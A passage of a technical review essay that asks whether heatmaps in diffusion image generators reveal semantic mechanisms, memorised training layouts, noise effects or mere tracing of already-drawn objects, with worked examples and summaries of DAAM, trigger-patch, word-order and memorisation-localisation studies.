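# Do localisation heatmaps in image generators show semantic mechanisms or memorised layouts?

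## What is a localisation heatmap, and what are the rival explanations of its shape?

A localisation heatmap is a grid of numbers that records how strongly each place in an image is associated with a word or with a feature inside the image generator. Researchers overlay it on the image, showing high values in warm colours. If the prompt is "a person on a beach", the heatmap for "person" may show a warm patch over the figure, with the outline of a head, a trunk and two legs. That shape has more than one possible explanation. It might come from a process that works out where a body belongs by combining the meaning of "person" with the rest of the scene. The generator might instead have copied the outline and its position from a training image. Or the heatmap might only trace a figure that something else put there.

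The answer matters because researchers use these maps to measure bias and to guide safety methods. *BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares the heatmap of a demographic concept such as gender with that of a profession, and treats their overlap as a measure of hidden bias, even when the prompt never mentions the demographic concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses heatmaps of internal activations to choose where a safety method should act in a picture. It shows example maps but leaves measuring them against true regions to future work.

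### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. In training, engineers add noise to captioned images and teach a network to predict that noise, so the model can later subtract it. Stable Diffusion, the openly released family of models behind much of the evidence on heatmaps, works on a latent grid, which is a compressed form of the image. The grid keeps the image's spatial arrangement, so its top left becomes the top left of the picture. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. A number called the seed determines the initial noise, the random grid at the start, so the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture.

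The prompt enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or markers for the start and end of the text. A text encoder turns each token into a vector. The older network design, the U-Net, shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again, and cross-attention layers at various sizes pass information from the text to the image. The newer diffusion transformers put text tokens and image patches into one sequence and update both in every layer. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) write in *ConceptAttention* that transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 have replaced U-Nets as the leading design, although most earlier work on interpreting image generators studied U-Nets.

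### Where the numbers come from

A cross-attention layer computes its weights as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

The network computes the queries, Q, from the image being formed, with one vector for each place on the grid. It computes the keys, K, from the text, with one vector for each token. QKᵀ is the table of their dot products, with one score for each pairing of a place and a token. Each vector has d entries, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax exponentiates the scores at each place and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the tokens. The layer uses these weights to mix another set of text vectors, the values V, and passes the mixture to that place. Each layer has several attention heads that run this computation in parallel, and each head has its own map.

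A small example has two tokens, "person" and "beach", and three places in a row. Let d be 4, so that √d is 2.

| Place | Dot products (person, beach) | Divided by 2 | Weight of "person" | Weight of "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

At the left, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the weight on "person" is 7.39 divided by 8.39, or 0.88. The cross-attention map for "person" is the column 0.88, 0.50, 0.12, which is warm on the left. Swapping the image content of the left and right places, while keeping the text the same, swaps their queries but leaves the keys unchanged. The map for "person" then becomes 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, which is warm on the right.

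A weight of 0.88 is the token's share of the total weight across all text tokens at that place, not the probability that a person stands there. The share therefore depends on the other tokens, which in real prompts include a start marker. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion consistently gives this marker a high weight, so they discard it and rescale the remaining weights before using the maps.

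### DAAM, the standard heatmap

One head in one layer at one step yields one small map, and a single image produces a great many of them. The best-known way of combining them is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced and tested on Stable Diffusion 2.0. While the model generates the image, DAAM records the weights of the chosen word in every head, every cross-attention layer and every denoising step. These maps differ in size, because the deeper layers of a U-Net work on coarser grids. DAAM therefore enlarges each of them to a common size with bicubic interpolation, a smooth form of resizing. Then it adds them up, place by place:

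D(x, y) = the sum, over all heads, layers and time steps, of the enlarged map at (x, y)

The result is a soft heatmap. To get a hard outline, DAAM keeps every place whose value reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value, and a fraction of 0.4 worked best. Because this cut-off is relative, the outline is never empty, even when the map has no real peak. Similarly, the heatmaps in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* display the top 20% of activations, so they always mark a fifth of the picture, whether or not the target is in it.

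Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on two sets of 100 generated images, one made from ordinary captions and one from captions in which they had swapped the nouns at random. They outlined the object for each countable noun by hand and measured the overlap as IoU, intersection over union:

IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If the heatmap marks 60 cells, the object covers 80 and they share 50, the union is 90 and the IoU is 50/90, or 0.56. The mean over many cases is the mIoU, which papers often multiply by 100. The published version, *What the DAAM* (2023), reports an mIoU of 58.8 to 64.8 for DAAM on nouns. A mask over the whole image scored about 20, and segmentation models trained on human-drawn outlines scored between 76 and 84 on the 80 kinds of object they were trained to segment.

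Overlap with an outline can be measured only for things that have one, so the researchers also asked people to rate maps for other words. They drew 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three raters judged each map on a five-point scale for how well the highlighting reflected the word. Mean scores for the classes of words that could be interpreted ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, with adverbs and numerals near "fair" and nouns and verbs near "good".

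These results are dated and concern a U-Net model from 2022, but researchers still use the method. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) uses DAAM as its baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) starts from the same maps but favours the attention heads most relevant to a concept instead of treating all heads equally.

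Tang and colleagues wrote that their rating study was meant to demonstrate "plausibility". A plausible map looks right to a person. Neither the ratings nor the overlap scores measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what causes the model's output. The test with swapped captions is the most relevant to memorisation. On those images DAAM still scored 57.9 to 60.8 on the known kinds of object, against 59.0 to 64.8 with ordinary captions, so a good match does not seem to need a familiar caption. But the test compares the map with the object in the finished picture, so it does not show what determined the object's position and outline.

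### Why a match with the object settles little

A map can trace an object without having helped to place it, because the network computes Q from the emerging image. Once the grid contains the rough beginnings of a body, whatever put them there, the queries at those places can match the key for "person", and the map takes on the body's shape. This is why the patch moved with the image content in the worked example.

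In some cases, a word can only be tracing what is already in the image. *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) combines the queries from a normal run with keys from a separate text, which may contain any word and has no influence on the image. In a picture generated from "monkey with hat walking", the map for "mouth" highlights the monkey's mouth. The prompt did not contain "mouth", so that word cannot have determined where the mouth appears.

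Helbling and colleagues use real photographs. They add noise to each photograph, pass it through a version of Flux and insert extra concept tokens, which receive information from the image patches without affecting them. Their maps compare the outputs of the attention layers rather than the attention weights. On a standard set of 4,276 photographs, their method scores 71.0 mIoU. DAAM scores 64.6 on the same photographs with the larger Stable Diffusion XL and 47.6 with Stable Diffusion 2. The model did not decide where the dog sits in a photograph, so accurate heatmaps of this sort show only that its internal features can be used to recognise a dog and locate it.

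Attention can shape the image as well as trace what is already there. During normal generation, the same weights that form the map multiply V and carry the word's content into the picture. The changed image gives new queries, and at the next step the word may match that place even more strongly. A sum over all steps cannot separate the attention's effect on the image from the image's effect on the attention. Timing helps a little. Chefer and colleagues stop adjusting the image halfway through a 50-step run because they observed that the final steps do not change where objects are. If that holds generally, the last maps in a DAAM sum describe positions that were already settled.

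Maps can also fail in the opposite way and highlight places where there is no object. Chefer and colleagues studied cases where the model leaves out something in the prompt, which they call catastrophic neglect. In their example, Stable Diffusion is asked for a cat and a frog but draws only the cat. The map for "cat" highlights the cat, while the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions because the image has no frog. The researchers then adjusted the latent grid during generation so that every subject token got a high weight in at least one place. The frog appeared, and its map highlighted it. They regard the maps as misleading in the neglected case and faithful in the repaired one, though the two images directly show only whether each map matches an object.

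They also warn that a high weight in one place may reflect only partial information from the word, such as a silhouette that resembles an animal's body part when the model never completes the animal. A warm patch shaped like a limb or trunk can therefore appear even when the picture contains no such animal. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) describes a related pattern in newer, Flux-type transformers, where early maps tend to be diffuse and fragmented when the finished image lacks or distorts an object, and compact when the image is good. The maps are therefore useful for predicting failures, but the patterns in them may not cause those failures.

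The choice of word also affects a heatmap's shape. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues measured DAAM outlines for "person" in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found an IoU of 22.7. When they replaced the word's vector with one tuned on a single annotated image, the IoU rose to 56.9. Tuning changed only the keys they used to compute the maps, not how the model generates images. A ragged or missing body shape is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a good representation of the body, and a neat shape is weak evidence of how the model produced the body.

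Xiao and Legrady treat attention as an attribution signal, not as an object mask or a complete account of the mechanism, and they warn that viewers may mistake the displays for proof of a causal link. (Whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all is an older dispute.) This caution matters for *BiasMap* because if a picture shows one figure who is both a woman and a doctor, the maps for "woman" and "doctor" will cover much of the same area. Even an unbiased model would produce some overlap, so a comparison is needed to tell how much of a given score exceeds that amount.

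### The rival explanations

A **semantic route** is a causal path by which the concept's content, together with the current scene, determines where the concept appears and what shape it takes. For example, the word "person" would help produce a body whose position, size and pose suit a particular beach scene. A word that produces the same standing figure in every picture has a causal effect, but not through a semantic route, because the scene doesn't affect the figure.

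A **memorised layout** is an arrangement tied to fixed positions in the image because particular training images had it. It may copy only part of a picture. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses masks of the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training images, which give a concrete standard for where a copied part begins and ends. **Spatial overfitting** is a training fault that can produce such layouts. The model learns the positions and outlines of training images so closely that they reappear where the prompt does not call for them. Getting a training image's layout back from its exact caption shows memory, whereas getting the same outline in the same spot from an unrelated prompt shows spatial overfitting.

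A third explanation is tracing, in which the map matches an object whose position and shape come from some other source. That source might be the initial noise, which can affect the layout before the words have much effect.

"Localisation" can also mean finding the layer, head or neuron in the network that computes something, which is different from finding a location in the picture. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), which studies generators that do not work by denoising, locates concepts by layer, scale and position. It reports an average IoU of 89.6 between the locations it finds for one concept under different seeds, and of 4.4 between those for different concepts. Such stability is desirable in a part of the network, which should do the same job from one picture to the next, but in a patch of the picture it would be a reason to suspect a fixed layout. A head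 may also be essential for drawing people even if its map does not reliably show where they stand.

The explanations separate once a researcher changes something. Suppose that the map for "person" has a body-shaped patch left of centre.

| Change | Semantic route | Memorised layout | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object moves, for example because the prompt puts the person on the far right or has them sit | The patch moves too, and its outline adapts to the new pose and surroundings | The old outline stays left of centre, or the person fails to move | The patch moves with the person |
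| The word changes, for example from "person" to "dog", with the seed and the rest of the prompt as before | The outline becomes that of a dog, in a place that suits a dog | The upright outline persists for as long as the rest of the prompt still calls up the training image | The patch changes only as far as the picture does |
| The seed changes | Place and outline vary with each scene and continue to suit it | The same outline returns in the same place | The patch fits whatever figure the new picture contains |

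Among the changes listed in the rows, a moving object gives some evidence against a memorised layout, but a semantic route and mere tracing predict the same thing about the map. Telling those two apart requires altering the word's influence and checking whether the object itself changes. Changing the word is informative mainly when the old outline survives. If the outline disappears, the reason may be a semantic route, or it may be that "person" was the word that triggered the memorised picture. Changing the seed is the easiest test to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Xiao and Legrady run all their prompts on the same 16 seeds because the choice of seed can strongly affect the output. Variation between seeds is therefore evidence against a rigid layout, but it doesn't show that meaning determined the placement, since the noise may have done so. Repetition doesn't prove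 copying either, because people in photographs often stand upright near the middle, and a model could learn that general pattern without memorising any one picture.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, and even of the same image. A training image may supply a figure's position while the prompt decides its clothes and the direction of its gaze. A copied outline may shift to suit a new background, so that its shape is memorised but its position responds to the scene. The mix may also vary between heads and between steps. A memorised layout could set the composition in the early steps, the prompt could then adjust the limbs, and the last maps could trace the result. DAAM adds all of these contributions into one grid, where they can look like a single, convincing body.

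## What besides meaning and memory can decide where a shape appears?

A heatmap that only traces a figure doesn't show why the figure appeared there. The cause could be the word's meaning or a memorised training image, but it could also be the random noise the model started from, regularities across a very large number of training pictures, or the tendency of some pixels to vary together. Any of these can produce a heatmap with a clean human outline.

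### The initial noise

Some regions of the initial noise attract objects. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, call such a region a trigger patch. To find these patches they drew 20,000 noise grids and used 25 prompts, five each for a stop sign, a bear, a sports ball, a handbag and an apple. They generated images from every grid, ran an object detector on the results, and measured how widely the centres of the detected objects were scattered:

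trigger entropy = ½ × (variance of the horizontal positions + variance of the vertical positions)

A low value means that objects generated from one noise grid keep appearing in the same place. For nearly 10% of the grids, all five sports-ball prompts produced a ball in almost exactly the same spot.

The researchers then cut a trigger patch out of one noise grid, pasted it into another, and counted a success when the detected object filled more than 75% of the pasted region. The patches with the lowest trigger entropy succeeded in 44.5% of cases. Fresh noise with the same mean and variance succeeded in 8.5%, and randomly chosen patches in 1.0%.

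These patches don't seem to be specific to any kind of object. The noise influences where the object appears, while the prompt decides what it is. Statistical tests showed that the patches are outliers, with values unusual for standard random noise. Ban and colleagues could also make them by hand. When they raised the standard deviation inside a patch from the usual 1 to 1.5, the patch attracted an object in 90.0% of cases. They also trained a detector to predict from the noise alone where objects would appear. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1, was 0.333 when it only had to predict the location and 0.091 when it also had to name the object.

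A convincing heatmap can depend on a trigger patch in the initial noise. The patch determines where the object appears, the word "person" makes a body form there, and the heatmap traces that body. If the word changes to "dog" and the seed stays the same, a dog is likely to appear in that spot. Someone who tries many prompts on one seed may see objects repeatedly appear in one place and mistake this for a memorised layout. Changing the seed helps to distinguish the two because it changes the noise.

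The prompt still has some influence on position. Ban and colleagues asked for objects "on the right side" and tried noises with a strong trigger patch in different places. When the patch was on the right, 63.5% of the images had the object there. When the patch was on the left, 35.0% had the object on the right, as the prompt asked, and 32.5% had it on the left. The rest had objects on both sides or were hard to judge. This comparison seems to use only one noise per condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but a larger test had a similar result. It used ten prompts that specified left or right, with 500 images for each. Ordinary noise put the object on the correct side in 57.08% of cases. When the researchers redrew the noise until their detector predicted an object on the requested side, the figure rose to 83.64%.

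Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, concluding that the noise sets the layout and the text only fills places within it. To find out why image generators so often draw the wrong number of objects, they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion transformer, on 5,000 synthetic pictures of line-drawn objects at random positions on a grey background. They then generated 3,000 images from one fixed noise grid, using every combination of 50 counts, 30 kinds of animal and 2 sentence templates in the prompts.

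A counting model located the animals in each image. The researchers grouped the images by n, the number of animals that actually appeared, and sorted the positions in each group into n clusters. If the noise fixes the layout, the cluster centres should stay where they are as n grows, and each extra animal should appear in a new place. They matched the centres for each count with those for the next and calculated the share of matched pairs that lay within a set distance of each other. With a distance threshold of 0.05, this share was at least 90% for 18 of the 20 counts from 11 to 30. With a threshold of 0.10, it was 100% for 17 of the 20.

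The clustering method may explain part of this stability, because it tends to spread its centres evenly over any dense cloud of points, and the analysis did not include a comparison group of images from mixed noises. Other results in the study do not depend on clustering. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 3,000 prompts on 100 noise grids and found that most grids tended to produce a particular number of animals. When the prompts asked for between 30 and 50, one grid tended to produce 23 and another 40. Both tendencies persisted in a model fine-tuned on 100,000 pictures instead of 5,000.

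They also trained versions of the model with the desired layout built into the noise. In the most successful version, they scaled the noise down to a tenth of its strength inside a box for each object. The share of images with exactly the right number of objects rose from 20.0% to 85.3%. Describing each object separately in the prompt raised it only to 25.8%.

However, the training pictures make this result more likely. Because the layouts were random, a caption about 38 crocodiles did not indicate where any crocodile belonged, so the model could learn positions only from the noisy image. Many ordinary prompts do constrain position, for example by putting a lamp on a desk. In a second dataset, with two to six objects in realistic scenes, building a layout into the noise raised accuracy from 74.8% to 86.3%, though there was also less room for improvement. The two studies suggest that noise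 can largely determine position when the prompt leaves it open, and that the noise and the prompt compete when the prompt specifies a position.

### Location priors and word order

As a control, Ban and colleagues shuffled the object positions between noise grids before training their detector. The detector could no longer learn anything about a particular grid, but it still scored 0.201, compared with 0.325 for the same kind of object with the correct positions. This is probably because objects tend to appear in similar parts of the picture whatever the noise, a tendency called a location prior.

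In *HiddenObjects*, Schouten, Siglidis and colleagues (2026) extracted location priors from diffusion models. They marked out 1,004 boxes of various sizes and positions in each of about 27,000 photographs of scenes. For every box, they used an inpainting model, which redraws a chosen part of an existing picture, to try to add a given object. A detector checked whether the object had appeared, and another model ranked the successful attempts. On average, the object appeared in only about 78 of the 1,004 boxes in a scene. In a sample of 450 boxes, the detector's result matched human judgements of whether the place was plausible in 87.1% of cases. Where the model can add an object is therefore quite sensitive to the scene.

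When Schouten and colleagues averaged their results over many scenes, kites appeared mostly near the top and boats and benches near the bottom. A bench could stand anywhere on the ground, but the average map favours the bottom centre. They show this bias in a heatmap but do not quantify it. They attribute such patterns to how people compose the photographs used to train diffusion models. The method may add to the bias, because a distant bench is small and usually higher in the frame, and the pipeline often fails to produce or detect very small objects.

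The preference for ground over sky fits a semantic mechanism, since it depends on what a bench is and where the ground lies in the scene. If the generator still favours the bottom centre when other places would suit the bench equally well, that preference doesn't fit a semantic mechanism. It could still produce a neat bench-shaped patch in a believable place on the heatmap for "bench", in picture after picture.

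The order of words can also determine positions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, found that image generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left, which they call Order-to-Space Bias. Their benchmark has 4,300 test cases, of which 2,100 concern text-to-image generation and the rest image editing. In 1,700 of the text-to-image cases the prompt names two entities and gives no hint about position, as in "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". The score for these cases is

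100 × |L − R| / (L + R)

where L is the number of images with the first entity on the left and R the number with it on the right. An even split scores 0, and a model that always uses the same side scores 100. The nine models scored between 52.6, for Stable Diffusion XL, and 91.6, for Qwen-Image. FLUX-dev scored 88.8, which means that the first entity was on the left in about 94% of the usable images.

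In the other 400 text-to-image cases, one arrangement is correct, such as a clock face with the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right. The models got the arrangement right in 79.5% to 93.6% of usable images when the prompt named the entities in their correct left-to-right order, but in only 14.1% to 28.2% when it named them in the reverse order.

This bias complicates a natural test of heatmaps. Suppose the prompt "a man and a woman" gives a body-shaped patch for "man" on the left, and "a woman and a man" moves the patch to the right. The text has clearly influenced where the man appears in both the image and the heatmap, but the two prompts mean the same thing. A change in wording can therefore move an object even if no semantic mechanism links the concept to its position.

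The influence of word order is also brief. Zhang and colleagues took 500 cases in which FLUX-dev showed the bias and reversed the order of the entities partway through generation. Reversing the order at the first step changed the final arrangement in about a quarter of cases, while reversing it at the fifth step did so in about 2%.

### Why a shared prior is not a memorised image

Location priors and word-order habits come from training data, as memorised layouts do, but they should not depend on any one picture. Zhang and colleagues examined 23,020 suitable pictures from LAION-2B-en-aesthetic, a large collection of captioned web images, and found that the entity named first in the caption was on the left in 89.2% of them. In another collection, DataComp-Large, the figure was 87.2% of 10,150 pictures. Deleting any one picture from the first sample would change its percentage by less than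 0.01 points, whereas a memorised layout should disappear if engineers delete its source and all near-copies before training.

A prior also contains less detail than a memorised layout. It may put the first entity on the left or a bench near the bottom, but it doesn't specify the exact line of a shoulder. The outlines of thousands of different people would average out to a blur, so a model that relies on the prior must still produce a particular outline some other way. A particular outline that recurs across many seeds is therefore better evidence of memorisation than a recurring general position.

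Zhang and colleagues also tested whether counterexamples could weaken the habit. They fine-tuned two models on 2,000 captioned pictures that included mirror images with unchanged captions, so that the same words went with both arrangements. FLUX-dev's score fell from 88.8 to 47.4 and Qwen-Image's from 91.6 to 50.8. A small set of general counterexamples was enough to weaken the habit, as one would expect if it came from a regularity across many pictures.

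A learned prior is harder to distinguish from a memorised layout when thousands of training pictures share nearly the same composition, as passport photographs do. A model that reproduces this composition has learned a very narrow prior. Whether it has also memorised a layout depends on whether researchers can trace the result to particular pictures or close copies of them.

### Structure from correlated pixels

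A heatmap can have structure even when no concept is involved. One example is the sensitivity heatmap, which records how much one pixel of a denoiser's output changes when each pixel of its input changes slightly. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, define it through gradients, or rates of change. Leaving aside the sum over colour channels, the definition is:

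G(p, q) = the average, over many noisy images, of |∂(output at pixel p) / ∂(input at pixel q)|

For a fixed output pixel p, the values for all input pixels q form a grid in the shape of the picture. Niedoba and colleagues calculated these grids for a model trained without text prompts on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. Half of the total sensitivity fell within a 3 × 3 pixel patch around the output pixel at low noise, and within a 13 × 13 pixel patch at high noise.

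For Gaussian data, one can work out the heatmap exactly. Let x be a clean image, written as a list of pixel values with a mean of zero. Its covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of pixels varies together. The noisy image is y = x + noise, where the noise at each pixel is independent and has variance σ². The best denoiser for such data multiplies y by a fixed matrix W, which minimises the average squared difference between x and Wy. Setting the derivative of this error with respect to W to zero gives

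W(Σ + σ²I) = Σ, and so W = Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹

In this equation, I is the identity matrix, Σ + σ²I is the covariance of the noisy image, and the Σ on the right is the covariance between the clean and noisy images. Since the output is Wy, the gradient of output pixel p with respect to input pixel q is the entry of W in row p and column q. The absolute values in row p are therefore the sensitivity heatmap for output pixel p.

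Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. With noise of σ² = 1, Σ + I has 2 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so its determinant is 2² − 0.8² = 3.36. A pixel's sensitivity to itself is (2 − 0.64) / 3.36, or about 0.40, and its sensitivity to the other pixel is (1.6 − 0.8) / 3.36, or about 0.24. The table also gives the results for uncorrelated pixels and for other amounts of noise.

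| Correlation | Noise variance σ² | Sensitivity to the pixel itself | Sensitivity to the other pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

When two pixels are correlated, the denoiser uses each to estimate the other. More noise makes a pixel's own value less reliable, so the other pixel's weight grows relative to the pixel's own, from about 17% of it at σ² = 0.1 to about 73% at σ² = 4. This is consistent with the wider patches that Niedoba and colleagues found at high noise.

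In most photographs, nearby pixels are more alike than distant ones, which makes the sensitivity heatmap a blob around the chosen pixel. But if a collection contains many pictures of people standing in the same part of the frame, pixels across the body may vary together, and the heatmap for a pixel on the chest could spread to the head and legs. The result might look like a body even though the denoiser has used only correlations between pixels, without a concept of a person or a memory of any individual photograph.

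Real denoisers are not linear, but *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are nearly linear and Gaussian at high noise, so the Gaussian case approximates them well at the start of generation. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, memorisation came from medium noise levels. A model trained on 1,000 images produced near-copies of them in 92.2% of samples. When the researchers replaced its denoiser at medium noise levels with one trained on 50,000 images, the rate fell to 0%. When they made the same replacement at high noise levels, the rate was 93.0%.

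Memorisation can give a sensitivity heatmap structure too. A denoiser that fits its training set perfectly outputs an average of the training images, weighted towards those closest to the noisy input. Differentiating this average shows that the sensitivity of pixel p to pixel q equals the covariance of their values under those weights, divided by σ². If two training images split the weight equally and show the same beach, one with a person and one without, the heatmap for a pixel on the person covers exactly the person's silhouette, because the images differ only there. When one image has all the weight, the covariance is zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the denoiser is copying that image perfectly. A silhouette in a sensitivity heatmap can therefore come from memorised images or from general correlations, and its absence does not rule out copying.

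### Does the structure come from the data or the network?

Researchers disagree about why trained denoisers rely so heavily on nearby pixels. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this reliance to the statistics of the data. The Gaussian calculation shows how this could work. A linear denoiser can use every input pixel to compute each output pixel, with no built-in preference for nearby ones, but it becomes local if correlations fall with distance.

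Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, emphasise the network's design. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited window of the input, called its receptive field. If this window is smaller than the image, the network cannot match the perfect denoiser, which compares whole images and can only reproduce training pictures. On this view, the limited window allows the model to create new images.

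Niedoba and colleagues compared four networks, including two transformers, and found that all four departed from the perfect denoiser in similar ways. They attribute this to a shared bias towards local processing. But attention in a transformer can reach across the whole image, and all four networks trained on the same photographs, so the training data could explain the similarity at least as well.

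The strongest evidence for the role of architecture comes from Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated images from the same noise with each. The standard version has three pooling layers, which shrink the image in stages, and it produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four pooling layers, which give it a larger receptive field, mostly copied training images, while a version with two produced distorted faces. Two other versions kept the standard receptive field, but one with fewer channels produced blurred images, and one with circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the picture as neighbours, produced images whose content no longer depended on location.

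The padding result matters for heatmaps because it suggests that position information can come from the network's design. Ordinary padding adds zeros around the edge of the picture, which can give a network information about distance from the border. Internal activations may then encode position, and a patch may stay in one part of the frame because a feature responds to that location. Attention sinks, tokens or places that draw a large share of the attention almost regardless of content, are another possible source of structure.

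Levine and Weiss conclude that neither data statistics nor locality is enough to explain how diffusion models create new images, which they say depends on how the architecture and the data fit together. Their experiment is good evidence that networks trained on the same data can produce very different images, although the training set was small and they do not claim that their theory covers networks as complex as a full U-Net. It is weaker evidence about sensitivity heatmaps, because they compared the generated images and did not measure which input pixels each network relied on. Pixel correlations could still explain much of the local structure in these heatmaps, even if the architecture determines whether the generated face is new, blurred or copied.

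## What does memorised layout look like when it is known to be there?

Researchers can test whether a heatmap picks out a memorised layout by trying it on confirmed copies. The standard collection comes from Ryan Webster, who in 2023 identified several hundred prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images. He sorted the copies into three groups, which Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) describe in *JaRS*. In a matching verbatim, the prompt is a training caption and the model returns the picture that went with it. In a retrieved verbatim, the model returns a training picture that had a different caption. In a template verbatim, the model reproduces one region of a training picture, such as a product, a room or a watermark, under different seeds while the rest of the image varies.

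Template cases matter most for heatmaps because they combine copied and new content in one image, so a correct map must be warm on the copied parts and cold elsewhere. When the model copies a whole picture, a map that is warm everywhere gets a perfect score without locating anything. Templates are also the closest known case to a body-shaped patch whose outline and position come from a training image while the clothes and colours are new.

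Measures that compare whole images often miss these cases. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined a common copy detector that counts a similarity above 0.5 as memorisation. They found that images with much the same copied region fell on both sides of that threshold, because differences elsewhere in the picture lowered some scores.

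### How researchers know where the copy is

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, by Kim and Lee, uses Webster's templates as a benchmark, with masks covering the parts that near-duplicate training images share. Webster's method generates images from suspect prompts and compares each with the template only inside the mask. If the mean squared difference there falls below a strict threshold, the image counts as a copy of that template. Whole-image copies get a full mask, and ordinary images get an empty one.

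These masks are a better standard than the object outlines used to score DAAM, because they show which part of the picture the model took from its training data. But the collection is small and lopsided. According to Kim and Lee, about 85% of the memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring company. When López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, removed duplicates and mismatched captions from the Stable Diffusion 1.4 cases, only 24 template images remained. Both models date from 2022.

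Kim and Lee score each method by the IoU between its map and the mask. For an ordinary image the correct map is empty, so an empty map scores 1 and a map with even one marked pixel scores 0. A method that never marks anything therefore scores 0.5 on a set in which half the images are ordinary. Each method also gets whichever cut-off gives the best average on the same images it is scored on, which slightly inflates all the scores.

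### Attention to the end of the prompt

Captions that recur many times in training can work like keys that call up a stored picture. That led researchers to look for memorisation in cross-attention. Ren and colleagues had used cross-attention patterns to detect and reduce memorisation in 2024. Chen and colleagues used them to find the copied region. Their method, Bright Ending, reads the marker that closes the prompt:

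B(x, y) = the attention weight that place (x, y) gives to the end token at the last denoising step

The end token summarises the whole prompt. By the last step, its map is nearly dark in ordinary images, apart from fine edges and scattered points, but large patches stay bright in memorised ones. Chen and colleagues interpret these patches as overfitting, in which the denoiser still depends heavily on the text when the image is almost finished.

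The experiment used 16 generated images for each of 300 memorised and 300 ordinary prompts, 9,600 in all. Attention to the end token was close to zero for the ordinary prompts and much higher for the memorised ones. It was higher for whole-image copies than for partial ones, and the researchers attribute this difference to the larger copied area.

That comparison shows that the maps are brighter when an image contains a copy, but not that the bright part is the copied part. Kim and Lee tested this by comparing the maps with the masks. On template cases from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Bright Ending had a mean IoU of 0.751, while marking the entire image would have scored 0.560. Bright Ending was a weaker detector than the box plots in the original paper suggest. When the cut-off for average map brightness was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, it flagged 39.0% of the memorised prompts.

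Bright Ending maps fit the masks well when the new part of the picture is plain, but they wrongly light up the new part too when it contains complex textures or structures. Kim and Lee connect this with an earlier finding that attention to the end token tends to be high in the foreground and low in the background. A figure could therefore be bright because it was copied or just because it is in the foreground, so the tracing problem also affects a map designed specifically to show memory.

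### Where the picture has no freedom to vary

The other methods start from the denoiser's output. A sensitivity heatmap goes blank where the denoiser returns a single stored image, so a blank heatmap can be a sign of copying.

Kim and Lee express it through curvature. Let x be the noisy latent grid, c the prompt, and p(x | c) the probability density that the model assigns to noisy grids for that prompt. For each entry i of the grid, the curvature is

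h_i = −∂² log p(x | c) / ∂x_i²

This measures how sharply the log-probability bends when only that entry changes. If α is the factor by which the noising process scales the clean image and σ² is the variance of the noise, the remaining uncertainty about the clean value at i is

Var_i = (σ² / α²) × (1 − σ²h_i)

The variance shrinks as the curvature grows and reaches zero when h_i = 1/σ². High curvature means that the model allows almost no variation in that part of the picture.

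But part of an image may vary little for reasons unrelated to memorisation. If the prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels should be nearly the same in every image. In the template tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, raw curvature scored 0.586, hardly better than marking the whole image.

Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of a baseline that fits the training data less closely:

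Δh_i = h_i (model with the prompt) − h_i (baseline)

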